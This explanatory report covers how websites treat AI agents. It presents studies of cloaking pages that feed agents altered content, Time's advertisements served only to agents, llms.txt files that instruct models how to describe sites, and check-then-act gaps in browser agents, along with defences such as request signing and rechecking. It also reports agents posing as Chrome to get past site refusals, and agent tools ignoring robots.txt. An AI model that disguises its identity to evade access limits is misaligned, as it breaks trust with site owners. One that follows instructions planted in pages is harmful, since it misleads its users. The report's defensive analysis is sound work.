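| Target of the cloaking | What the machine receives | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | A page written to rank well | The spammer's real page, after clicking on the result |
| Security scanner | A harmless page or an error | The phishing page |
| AI agent | An altered page | The agent's answer, and the ordinary page if the person opens the link |

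Search cloaking "had a witness", as Chen and colleagues put it, because the spammer earned nothing unless a user clicked through to the hidden page, and that user could report it. Cloaking aimed at an agent can succeed as soon as the agent reads the page. A user who follows the agent's citation sees the harmless version and may conclude that the agent made a mistake.

Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their declared names and other characteristics to blend in with human visitors. This would weaken filters aimed at agents but also prevent honest sites from recognising agents. Chen and colleagues recommend that a service which answers questions from web pages also fetch each page as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. This check would have exposed both SPLX pages, because SPLX's server used the declared name to decide which version to send.

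Comparing two copies of a page would not expose a site that sorts visitors by network address if both requests came from the same data centre, because the copies would match. The user's own browser would provide a more independent second copy. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed a similar check for search engines, in which the browser compares a short summary of the page it receives with a summary of the crawler's copy. They warned that frequently updated pages would cause false alarms and that a summary of a signed-in page could reveal private information. An agent that used this method to check an unfamiliar link would also have to open the link in the user's browser before knowing whether it was safe.

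## How often do websites treat AI agents differently from browsers?

JFrog and SPLX showed that a site can deceive an agent, but only on pages they had built themselves. Popular websites are much more likely to refuse an agent than to send it an altered page. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under various names, including ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software uses when it opens a page for a user. Under that name, 74% of the sites sent the same page that Chrome received, 5% sent an altered page and 21% refused.

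An altered page is harder for an agent to detect than a refusal, because nothing indicates that a browser would have received different content.

### How the study isolated the name

A site can react to a visitor's name, software or network address, so a test that changes several of these at once can't show which one mattered. In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) describes requesting articles from the magazine Time with curl, using the name of OpenAI's crawler, and receiving errors. Lane at first concluded that the magazine blocked the crawler, but a Python program that sent the same name received the articles. Lane thinks the site's bot filter had detected curl by how it sets up an encrypted connection.

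Chen and colleagues changed only the name:

1. They started with a list of the 10,000 most popular domains, of which 6,648 returned a web page to Chrome. After merging domains that belonged to the same site and dropping failed visits, they had 4,705 sites. They tested each site's home page and up to two other pages.
2. They requested each page under 15 names in random order, with one Chrome request before the others, one after them and one at a random point in between.
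3. All 18 requests came from the same university network and the same program, which imitated Chrome's connection settings.
4. They counted a refusal if a request got an error, a block page or no answer within 25 seconds while all three Chrome requests succeeded.
5. They compared the text of the remaining pages with the first and last Chrome copies.

The comparison had two parts: the difference in text beyond a page's ordinary variation, and a count of added words.

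The count also allows for a page's normal changes. Suppose the agent's copy of a news page has 45 words in sentences that neither Chrome copy contains. The last Chrome copy has 12 words that the first lacks, and the first has 8 that the last lacks, so the normal change is the average, 10 words. Subtracting that from 45 leaves an excess of 35 words. The threshold for added words was between 8 and 16, depending on how much the page normally changed, so the method would flag this page even if the rest of the text matched.

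The Chrome request at the random point measures the method's false alarm rate, because there was no reason for a site to treat it differently from the other two. The researchers used half of the sites to choose thresholds that would flag this request on at most 1% of sites. On the other half, the thresholds flagged it on 0.9% of sites.

They also fetched every flagged page again four to five days later. For the AI names, 98.6% of the refusals and 90% of the alterations recurred, so most of the differences from Chrome were stable. The method had flagged Chrome itself on 41 pages, but only 5 of these were flagged again, so most of the false alarms were due to chance.

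### Who gets refused

The table shows results for ten of the names. A site counts if it refused or altered any of the pages tested.

| Name in the request | What normally uses it | Refused | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, at a random point | A browser | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | A browser | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An invented research bot | Nothing | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | Anthropic's tool for opening pages on request | 17.7% | 3.2% |
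| Perplexity-User | Perplexity's tool for opening pages on request | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI's tool for opening pages on request | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI's crawler for training data | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic's crawler for training data | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Googlebot | Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| python-requests | A common programming library | 23.1% | 2.6% |

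Sites refused the invented bot much less often than ChatGPT-User, so about three quarters of the ChatGPT-User refusals depended on OpenAI's name. But sites refused requests labeled Googlebot just as often as those labeled ChatGPT-User, although few sites want to keep Google's search crawler out. Google publishes the network addresses its crawlers use, so a site can tell that a "Googlebot" on a university network is fake. Sites may have refused many of the supposed AI agents because they could tell those were fake too.

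To test this, Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's fetch tool to request 180 pages whose sites had refused their imitation of Claude-User. The real tool uses the same name but connects from an address that Anthropic has published. It received 77% of the pages and skipped another 14% because of the site's stated rules or an opt-out, while the sites blocked only 2%. If these pages are typical, the 17.7% refusal rate for Claude-User would fall to about 4% for the real tool.

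The real tool also ran on different software, so the address may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers didn't run this test on OpenAI's or Perplexity's tools. Still, the result suggests that the "one in five" figure applies to agents that can't prove who runs them, such as those a small company builds from open software. Agents from the largest AI companies probably do better.

Many refusals come from companies that deliver a site's pages to its visitors. Cloudflare and Akamai do this for 49% of the sites in the study, and those sites accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Akamai often refused any bot; 32% refused the invented bot and 45% refused ChatGPT-User. Of the sites behind Cloudflare, 0.9% refused the invented bot and 27% refused ChatGPT-User, which suggests a rule that names AI agents specifically.

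Travel sites refused the three tools that open pages on request 37% of the time, compared with 29% for online shops and 12% for software and documentation sites. An agent that books flights will run into more refusals than one that looks up programming instructions. In a sample of less popular sites, ranked between 10,000 and one million, 8% to 11% refused these tools, while about 20% to 22% refused the training crawlers.

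Sites have ordinary reasons to turn bots away. One publisher told Digiday (*Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*) that the drop in bot traffic saved almost enough to pay for the blocking service. A site's refusal to serve an agent is therefore weak evidence that the link is dangerous. In the study, 82% of refusals used the general code 403, "Forbidden", and 3.9% used code 402 to ask for payment.

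### Stated rules and actual refusals

Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that sets out what bots may open, though compliance is voluntary. Reading these files is easier than testing how sites respond, but it gives a poor estimate of how often sites refuse agents. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of refusals of the on-request tools came from sites whose robots.txt did not prohibit those tools, and that 62% of the sites that prohibited such a tool in robots.txt served it anyway.

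Earlier studies found the same mismatch. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) tested the 10,000 most popular sites under two Anthropic names. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) used the same names to compare reputable news sites with misinformation sites, as classified by Media Bias/Fact Check. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the robots.txt files of the top million sites. The table compares the results for ClaudeBot because most of the studies tested that name.

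| Sites | Refused ClaudeBot's request | Prohibited it in robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000, October 2024 | 14% (refused both Anthropic names) | 2% of the refusing sites |
| Reputable news, 2025 | 24.8% | 42.2% |
| Misinformation, 2025 | 25.6% | 3.0% |
| Top million, August and September 2025 | Not tested | 9.1% |
| 4,705 popular sites, October 2026 | 27.8% | 13% (training crawlers in general) |

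Refusals may have become more common since 2024, but the increase from 14% to 27.8% exaggerates the change. The earlier researchers counted only sites that refused both names. They also couldn't test 1,487 sites, which blocked their browser whatever name it used. Excluding those sites raises the 2024 rate to about 17%.

Reputable news sites and misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot about equally often, but their robots.txt rules were very different. In May 2025, 45% of the reputable sites prohibited ChatGPT-User in robots.txt, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites prohibited any single AI user agent. An agent that obeys robots.txt may therefore have more trouble checking a claim against reliable sources than finding the claim on an unreliable site.

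Not all AI agents obey robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* reports that ChatGPT's and Meta's built-in tools obeyed it on test sites in November 2024. Of 23 third-party tools that ChatGPT apps used to open pages, 20 never requested the file.

According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), most earlier research treats AI crawlers as a single class or focuses on those that collect training data. But sites often distinguish between AI crawlers. Among the top million sites, 10.6% prohibited GPTBot but only 6.5% prohibited ChatGPT-User. A single figure for "AI crawlers" may therefore overstate how often sites object to an agent that opens one page for one person.

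### What sites change

Chen and colleagues found that 3.2% to 4.6% of sites altered at least one page, depending on which AI name they tried. The rate for a bot they invented was 2.9%, so only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points were specific to AI. Many of the altered pages were shorter or different versions that the site sent to anything it didn't recognise as a browser.

Some changes helped the agent. A few sites whose pages need JavaScript to display their text sent AI agents a version they could read without running scripts. An agent that treated every difference as an attack would reject these pages too.

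The researchers manually reviewed the added text that mentioned AI or seemed to address it. Only four sites had text for AI systems that browsers did not receive. Two had documentation for coding agents, and one had an introduction for AI readers of its documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's advertisement in its pages for AI agents but not in the same pages for browsers or for requests under Googlebot's name.

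### Time's advertisements for agents

The description matches Time, which had begun selling ads aimed at AI agents a few months earlier. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the magazine works with the advertising company Mobian, and Ally Bank was among the first buyers. Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, said that an advertiser who influences ChatGPT may reach everyone who uses it, rather than just one person. MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* reports that The Register independently reproduced the finding that Time sent AI crawlers different content.

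Lane found that Time's server sent browsers an ordinary web page and AI agents a plain-text version of the same article. About a quarter of the plain-text pages had an advertisement between the headline and the article. The advertisement made up 41% to 70% of each of those pages and included questions a person might ask an assistant, such as which online banks charge no fees for cash machines, with answers that named the advertiser first.

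The advertisement's links point to Time's own domain and reach Ally's site after two redirects. An agent that checked only the first host would approve them as links to Time.

Each advertisement starts with a label saying it is sponsored content. Lane gives Time credit for this but doubts that the label will reach users, because many AI systems split a page into pieces and retrieve only the ones that seem relevant. A piece from the middle of the advertisement would contain the bank's claims and Time's name as the source, but not the label.

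Perplexity blocked the advertisements within two weeks of the first report. Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’* adds that Perplexity threatened to lower the ranking of publishers that use them. Goodhart replied that the advertisements give models accurate, up-to-date information about brands, which a model can use or ignore. But users who open the cited article in a browser won't see the advertisement, so they can't evaluate it themselves.

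### Text for AI readers that anyone can open

Most text aimed at AI systems also appears in the pages sent to browsers. Chen and colleagues searched for phrases typical of prompt injections and of attempts to influence AI answers. They found matches in the pages that 77 sites sent to agents, and 76 of those sites sent browsers the same text.

Some sites publish a separate file, llms.txt, to describe themselves to language models. The researchers found one on 1,144 of the 6,648 domains (17%). Only about 70 sites used the file to steer the model, by telling it how to describe the site, which pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of the site's products to recommend.

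To test whether these instructions worked, the researchers asked six open models 118 questions about 59 of the sites, with and without the instruction in the file. The share of answers that agreed with the instruction was 50.0% without it and 56.9% with it. When the researchers warned the models to treat text from the web as untrusted, the shares were 46.8% and 53.5%. The warning lowered both shares slightly but barely changed the effect of the instruction.

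If an agent quotes such an instruction, its user can open the file to check it. To see Time's advertisement, the user would have to know how to request the page under an AI agent's name.

### How much the differences change an agent's answer

Chen and colleagues also gave the six models 331 altered pages and 38 refusals. Each model wrote a summary and answered a question about what the site offered, first from a browser's copy and then from the agent's copy. Another model judged whether a user would get materially different information.

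Two browser copies of the same page led to different answers in up to 25% of comparisons. Missing text raised that rate by 61 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model, and replaced text raised it by 31 to 60. A second judge agreed with the first 88% of the time.

Refusals had the largest effect, at 83 to 100 points, but this figure is weak evidence of how a careful agent would behave, because the models had to answer from the block page as though it were the site's content. If a fetch tool passes on the 403 code, the agent can tell the user that it couldn't open the page.

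The results for altered pages are more worrying because those pages usually come with an ordinary success code. But altered pages are much rarer, and the researchers chose pages where the text had changed, so the figures measure what happens once a site has altered a page, not how often an agent's answers are wrong.

### Why the rates do not apply to suspicious links

The study covers popular sites during one week of October 2026. Few phishing pages would appear on a list of the most visited domains, or stay there for long. CrawlPhish found cloaking scripts on 31% of the known phishing sites it examined. An agent that opens a link from an unexpected email should not assume there is only a 5% chance that the page is altered.

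The method would also have missed some alterations on popular sites. It missed changed images and found only 42% of the smallest cuts in pages the researchers had altered themselves. The researchers did not log in, search or fill in forms, so they couldn't see whether a shop gave agents a different price at the checkout.

They also couldn't send requests from an AI company's own addresses. A site that checked the address and altered its pages only for the real ChatGPT would have refused their imitation or sent it the ordinary page. The rates of alteration are therefore minimums for agents that can prove their identity.

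### The cost of giving an honest name

An agent can often get past a website's refusal by identifying itself as Chrome. Chen and colleagues tested this with a simple program that doesn't run a full browser, using sites that served an ordinary browser but refused the program when it used an AI name. Changing the name to Chrome eliminated 61% of the refusals on the university network and 69% on a home connection.

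In a comparison across 1,028 sites, about 10% refused the simple program even when it called itself Chrome, so those refusals depended on something other than the name. More sites, 19%, refused a full browser that called itself ChatGPT-User, and its honest name was the only obstacle.

An agent that calls itself Chrome is more likely to get access to a site than one that gives its real name. If the site uses that name to decide who gets an altered page, the agent will also receive the page its user would see, which makes its inspection more reliable. A company that wants its agent to work well therefore has two reasons to conceal what it is.

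Chen and colleagues connect this incentive to Cloudflare's August 2025 accusation that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers to get around sites' restrictions. They do not recommend the practice. If many agents posed as browsers, sites would have to rely more on network addresses and software characteristics, and could end up blocking people with unusual browsers.

The researchers would prefer to solve this by letting an honest agent prove its identity. The largest AI companies can already do this by publishing their network addresses. A small developer who rents servers from a cloud provider can't, because the addresses belong to the provider and other customers may use them later.

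### How an agent could sign its requests

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the problem. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that agents sign their requests with a cryptographic key:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
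2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The request includes the signature, its expiry time and the address of the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it has saved.
4. The site checks the signature. If it is valid, whoever sent the request had a signature from the holder of that private key.

In the third step, the site must not automatically follow redirects. The address is the agent's identity under this system, so the key has to come from the address the agent named.

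Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. An operator with a bad reputation can start again with a new address. The simplest signature covers only the site's host name and the address of the key, so anyone who obtained a copy could use it to request other pages from the same site until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours and allows agents to sign more of the request, such as the path.

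Signing would help when a site refuses an agent because it can't distinguish it from an impostor, but not when the site correctly identifies the agent and still blocks it. The test with Anthropic's tool suggests that impostors are the bigger problem, at least for that company.

### The objection that a provable name helps sites discriminate

A site that can recognise an agent with certainty can reliably send it a different page. Meunier and Major, who support signing, include "Providing different content to bots" in their list of uses for a signed identity.

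*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) explains why varying content by audience is disputed. Some think a site has the right to decide what it tells each audience. Others worry that powerful sites could tell audiences different things without anyone knowing. Anecdotal evidence suggests that sites more often remove information, such as prices, for bots they distrust than add information for bots they trust. Nottingham's draft expired in October 2026 and has no formal standing, but the working group's own draft still refers to it.

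Signing could also make cloaking harder for outsiders to discover. Lane found Time's advertisements by sending requests under the names of AI crawlers, and Chen and colleagues used the same approach. If Time had sent the advertisements only in reply to signed requests, neither test would have revealed them. The AI company could still compare the page it receives after signing a request with the page an ordinary browser receives, but it would have to make some requests without identifying itself, which signing is meant to make unnecessary.

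Rescorla and Barnes (2026) warn in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* that a housing site could recognise and block a bot that checks for discrimination, and that a shop could block one that compares prices. They propose that an independent organisation vet each bot and issue it a credential. A site would learn that the organisation had approved the bot, but not which bot it was. The site could still limit how many requests each bot makes.

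Because the credential is anonymous, a site couldn't use it to block one badly behaved bot or to review what a particular bot had done. Rescorla and Barnes also warn that their design has not yet had a significant security analysis. The design would make it harder for a site to single out Claude or ChatGPT for an altered page, although the site might still recognise them by network address. Depending on who receives the credentials, a site could still send one page to all bots and another to people.

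## Can a destination change between inspection and action?

Even a site that treats every visitor alike can send an agent one page at ten o'clock and another at noon. In the forum example, the short link might lead to a newer release by the time the agent reopens it. An attacker could also replace a harmless page with a harmful one after the agent inspects it but before the agent acts.

### From file names to web addresses

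The time-of-check to time-of-use gap is an old problem in operating systems. Suppose an office printing program runs with administrator rights, so it can open any file. It is supposed to print only what the person asking may read:

1. A user asks the program to print `/tmp/letter`.
2. The program checks that the user may read that file, which is the user's own letter.
3. The user replaces the letter with a shortcut of the same name that points to the payroll file.
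4. The program opens `/tmp/letter` and prints the payroll.

The check was correct when the program made it, but the program was wrong to rely on the file name twice. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a file name is not a stable reference to a particular file. Operating systems offer two main remedies. A program can open the file first and check it through the resulting handle, which stays attached to that file whatever happens to the name. Or it can use an operation that checks and opens the file in a single step, which leaves no time for a change.

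A web address is also a name, but the web has no equivalent of a file handle. Each new request gets a new response, which the server controls. The owner of a short link can point it somewhere else. A server can return a different redirect to a second request, or the page can change while every address stays the same.

The gap between inspection and action lasts a few seconds if an agent reads a page and then clicks something on it, but it can last years if someone approves a domain once and never checks it again. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied image collections that consist only of web addresses and captions. The compilers saw the images when they made the list, but AI developers download them later. By then some of the domains had expired and were for sale. For $60, the researchers could have taken control of 0.01%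 of the images in one popular collection, LAION-400M.

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviews 39 papers and finds that software makes the same mistake with permissions, files and tool descriptions, treating each as "checked once and trusted forever".

### Sixty-six tasks with a gap between tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this problem in agents' sequences of tool calls. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. They removed the tasks that test prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls, since the problem requires a check and a later use. This left 66 tasks.

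The researchers then reviewed each task's reference solution by hand and labelled the task vulnerable if one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged. By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable, meaning that they gave an attacker an opportunity, whether or not an attack would succeed.

They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent's main model:

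| Defence | How it works | Result on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring state | GPT-4o labels each ordered pair of tools that could form a check and a use. Software halts the agent before it completes such a pair. | Detected 25% of the vulnerable reference solutions and 14% of the agent's own vulnerable plans |
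| Fusing tools | Software combines the check and the use into one tool call | The average time between them fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks |

With all three defences together, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent actually made) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight of the 66 tasks to about five. The paper gives no margin of error, and a difference of three tasks could easily be chance, because a model may plan the same task differently each time.

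The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the hand labels, which mark vulnerable plans in 55 of the 66 tasks, or 83%. The 12% probably counts only what the monitor detected. The monitor caught 14% of the agent's vulnerable plans, and 14% of 55 is about eight, or 12% of the 66 tasks. If so, both figures left out most vulnerable sequences, and the fall is weak evidence of how many remained.

Fusing tools had a clearer effect, shortening the gap in the combined test by 95%, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, but only by removing the model's processing time between the two steps. An agent could fuse confirming that the link still leads to `files.example.net` with downloading the file, because ordinary software can do both, but it could not fuse reading an unfamiliar page with acting on it, because the model has to process the page before selecting an action.

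### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues studied the delay between looking at a page and acting on it within a single step of a browser agent. The agent looks at the page, a model spends several seconds choosing an action, and the browser then performs it, even if the page has changed. On the Forbes home page, for example, an advertisement can appear over the spot the agent has decided to click.

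The researchers tested ten popular open-source agents on nine pages they had built and on five real sites: eBay, Amazon, Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap and Google Sheets. (Rashidi describes these as "many real websites".) Each agent failed either all the cases of a given kind or none of them:

| What changed | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layout | A subscription pop-up covers the button the agent is about to click | 5 | 7 of 10 |
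| The data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Whether a step is still valid | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes select a button by its identity in the page's code, while the other seven click on a position on the screen. If a button selected by identity disappears, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. Selecting by identity did not help when the correct button stayed in place but the price beside it changed.

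These results show that agents don't notice such changes. They don't show how often pages change at a bad moment, because the researchers timed the changes on their own pages. Some failures were also mild. On Yahoo Finance, for example, an agent failed if it reported a share price that had since changed.

As a defence, the researchers had the browser record changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model was processing. If anything changed, the software cancelled the action and alerted the user. They added this to one of the ten agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. No run failed, although every case had produced a failure without the defence. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's standing instructions made no measurable difference.

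A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the final check and the click. An attacker can't see when the model will finish thinking, so hitting this gap takes luck. If thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 15 seconds, one well-timed change has a 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%, chance of hitting the gap. The attack succeeded twice in 1,000 real attempts with a fixed time and three times in 1,000 with random times. The paper does not explain why these rates are so far below 2.6%, beyond noting that real delays do not follow the simple model.

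The zero failure rate does not show that the agent completed its tasks, since an agent that always stopped would also have a zero failure rate. CoinMarketCap updates the price of Bitcoin every few seconds, so an agent that thinks for ten seconds would find a change almost every time and might never act. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can cause unnecessary pauses, but they don't measure how often this happens.

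The defence also covers only changes that reach the browser. If the owner of a short link changes where it leads, the link on the page looks the same, so the agent would click it and arrive somewhere new.

### Tying the action to the inspection

Four other defences try to make sure that the agent acts on what it inspected. They protect against different changes:

| Defence | The short link leads elsewhere | The page changes at the same address | The file behind the button changes | The price changes at checkout |
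|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the copy already fetched | Protected | Protected | Protected if the agent saved and inspected the file | Not possible |
| Pin the resolved address | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Compare a cryptographic hash | Detected if the content differs | Detected, along with harmless changes | Detected | Of little use on a page that keeps changing |
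| Check again just before acting | Detected | Detected if the check covers what changed | Detected only if the agent examines the file again | Detected, except in the last moment |

**Acting on the copy** is the closest equivalent of a file handle. An agent can write its summary from the text it has already read, or install the exact file it examined instead of downloading it again. The site's owner cannot alter that copy afterwards. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) likewise recommends that, in software projects, the computer run the snapshot that the checker verified.

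It also describes how this can fail when the program reads further files that nobody checked. An installer that downloads components when it starts has this weakness, because the agent inspected the installer but not the components. A saved copy also doesn't help when the action has to happen on the live site, such as buying a ticket.

**Pinning the resolved address** means reopening the address where the link ended instead of following the link again. In the forum example, the agent would reopen `https://files.example.net/setup` at noon, even if the short link now led elsewhere. This protects against a repointed short link or an altered redirect, but the page at the pinned address can still change, and its domain can pass to a new owner. If the redirect was temporary, pinning could also send the agent to a page that the site no longer wants visitors to use.

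An agent has to know an address to pin it. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up an endless redirect and found that OpenAI's fetch tool followed one redirect and Anthropic's followed nine. Before pinning the resolved address, a developer would have to test whether Anthropic's tool returns it.

Pinning works best when the address identifies a fixed version. On a code-hosting site, a branch name such as "main" leads to the newest version of a project, while a commit identifier leads to one snapshot. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* reports that some review systems approve a change and then fetch the code by branch name, so they run whatever the name points to at the time of the fetch.

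A **cryptographic hash** is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Functions such as SHA-256 give a different fingerprint if one byte changes, and they are designed to make it impractical to find another file with the same fingerprint. An agent can record the hash of the file it inspects and compare it with the hash of the file it is about to use. A match shows that the file is the same, though it may still be unsafe.

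The agent can instead compare the file's hash with the one the file's makers published. This could also reveal that someone had replaced the file before the agent first saw it. The check works only if the published hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't alter. If the hash is on the same page as the download button, anyone who takes over that page can change both.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared 3.3 million images from a 2018 collection with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected 62% of the images that were still available, including any that a site had only resized. A looser hash tolerates small edits, but attackers can design images to fool it.

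A published hash reveals a changed file only if software checks it. Two of the older collections in the study came with hashes. For each, Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts and found only one that verified the files.

**Checking again just before acting** is the most flexible of the four defences. The agent can follow the link again to confirm that it ends at the same address, or reread the page to confirm that the relevant facts still hold. *Web$hell* (2026) describes a browsing tool that does this when an agent has to reopen a page. If the tool can't confirm that the button the agent chose is still there, it returns the current page without pressing anything.

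A check for changes to the page has to look at the live page. *Nexus* (2026) describes a guard that rejects an action if the software has recorded a newer view of the page since the agent made its plan. In a test with only two attempts per condition, the guard stopped both outdated actions when a newer view existed, but let both through when the page had changed and the software had not recorded a newer view.

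### What the second check should compare

A second check can test whether anything has changed or only whether the facts that matter still hold. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches on a database rather than on web pages. They took 16 operations that an agent might perform, such as deleting a file or granting a permission, and changed the data just before each one. Some changes made the operation unsafe, while others, such as a new entry in an audit record, did not matter.

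A check that blocked the operation whenever the record's version number had changed let nothing unsafe through in the main test, but it also blocked 80% of the harmless cases. A check of the specific conditions for the operation blocked no harmless cases and stopped every danger on its list, but it missed all five unlisted dangers that the researchers tried afterward.

The researchers also tested a check followed by a separate write to the database, which resembles an agent that rereads a page and then clicks. When they forced a change between the two steps, 45.5% of the operations were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, the rate was at most 0.2%. The random test is a better guide to the risk on a busy but honest website, while the forced test better represents an attacker who can predict when the agent will act.

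Software, not the model, should record what the agent saw. In one version of the test, the model had to repeat the version number it had been shown. Some of the small open models often wrote a different number, and when that number matched the changed record, the check passed. As a result, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe operations, compared with none when the software stored the number. A model asked to copy a long hash or address could make a similar mistake.

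The wording of a refusal also affected what the model did next. When the refusal mentioned only a version change, and the model reread a possibly outdated copy of the data, it retried the unsafe operation after 48.2% of refusals. When the refusal included the failed condition and its current value, this fell to 1.6%. A message like "The total has risen to $700" is therefore probably more useful to an agent than "the page has changed".

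Neither the agent nor the browser can freeze a live checkout page, because the price and stock depend on the seller's server. Stopping at every change would make many purchases impossible, so the agent should reread the total, the item and the seller immediately before it pays. If the user's limit is $600, a rise from $500 to $510 need not stop the purchase, but a rise to $700 should. Checking only the price would miss a subscription the site had added to the basket.

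Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers let an agent briefly freeze part of a page, or submit a click with a condition that the browser verifies as it performs the click. Either would close the fraction-of-a-second gap between the agent's last check of the page and its click, but the price could still change on the server. The server therefore has to check the condition as it accepts the order. The web already has a standard mechanism for this, the "If-Match" header, which a client can send so that the server acts only if the item is still the version the client saw. This protects a buyer from a badly timed price change but not from a dishonest seller, who controls the server that does the checking.

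### How a fetch tool's cache affects the gap

A fetch tool that stores copies of pages can reduce the chance that an agent acts on different text from what it inspected. If the agent requests a page again ten minutes after inspecting it, the tool may return the stored copy even if the site has changed. The agent may not know that it is acting on a copy.

When the agent inspects a page through the same cache and then acts in a live browser, the copy it inspected may already have been hours old, so the page has had longer to change than the agent's record of the task suggests. Rechecking through the same tool doesn't help, because the agent may get the old copy again and conclude that nothing has changed.

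Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues tested whether fetch tools reuse stored copies of pages by changing pages on their own sites and watching which requests arrived. The tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused copies and shared them between customers, so an agent can inspect a copy that was fetched for someone else. After a page changed, OpenAI's tool began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's kept giving outdated ones for a day or more.

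Even after OpenAI's tool had fetched the updated page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still reflected the old version. The researchers could not see inside the service to find out why.

Sites can send an instruction called Cache-Control that limits how long others may reuse a page, but the three tools largely ignored it. Partway through the study, Anthropic's tool began refetching pages marked "no-store", which means that nobody should keep a copy, but it did so less consistently on public sites.

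The researchers also asked about roughly 90 frequently updated home pages. Anthropic's tool answered from a copy more than an hour old in 65% of cases, and from one more than a week old in 7%. This may not matter for an encyclopedia article, but a download page can get a new owner within a week.

Caches also store errors. After the researchers fixed a page that had returned an error, Anthropic's tool kept reporting the error for as long as they tested, up to about 11 hours. An agent that relied on the tool could tell a user that a working link was dead.

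Of these three companies, only Anthropic gives developers both the time of retrieval and a way to request a fresh copy. In versions of the tool dated March 9, 2026, or later, developers can set "use_cache" to false to bypass stored copies. An agent could inspect a cached page, then request a fresh copy before acting and compare the two. If they differ, the page may have changed, or the site may send different content to different visitors.

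## What does it cost to resolve and inspect first?

Inspecting a link before acting on it usually takes at least one extra request, and checking it again just before acting takes another. A request is extra only if the agent would have avoided it by acting straight away. An agent that has to summarise an article must open the link anyway, so its first request isn't extra. An agent that opens twenty links to find out which are safe, and then uses one, has made nineteen extra requests.

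### Time, tokens and rate limits

Published figures for the delay that redirects add are poor. Gupta's thesis cites an earlier study that found a 54% "performance overhead" for short links. If that refers to loading time, a page that normally loads in one second would take about 1.5 seconds. Koop, Tews and Katzenbeisser (2020) write in *In-Depth Evaluation of Redirect Tracking and Link Usage* that a redirect takes "only a few milliseconds", but they did not measure it. This figure is probably too low when a redirect leads to a new host, because the client first has to look up the host and set up an encrypted connection.

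Most redirect chains are short, which limits the delay. Of the roughly 54,000 chains whose length Koop and colleagues list, 77% passed through one intermediate domain and 98% through no more than three. The model is likely to take longer to judge the page than the redirects take to resolve. The browser agents that Jiang and colleagues tested spent several seconds choosing each action, and judging a page before using it adds a similar step.

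Reading the page also uses tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure and charge for text. Anthropic estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page of 10 kB, 25,000 for a long documentation page and 125,000 for a research paper PDF. It charges nothing for the fetch itself. An agent that inspected thirty average pages would read about 75,000 tokens.

Developers can reduce this cost. In a newer version of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write a short program to filter a page before reading it. That suits an agent looking for one fact, but the filter, like the smaller model in Claude Code, could discard details that an inspection needs. Resolving a link without reading the page is much cheaper, because ordinary software can follow the redirects and give the model only the final address.

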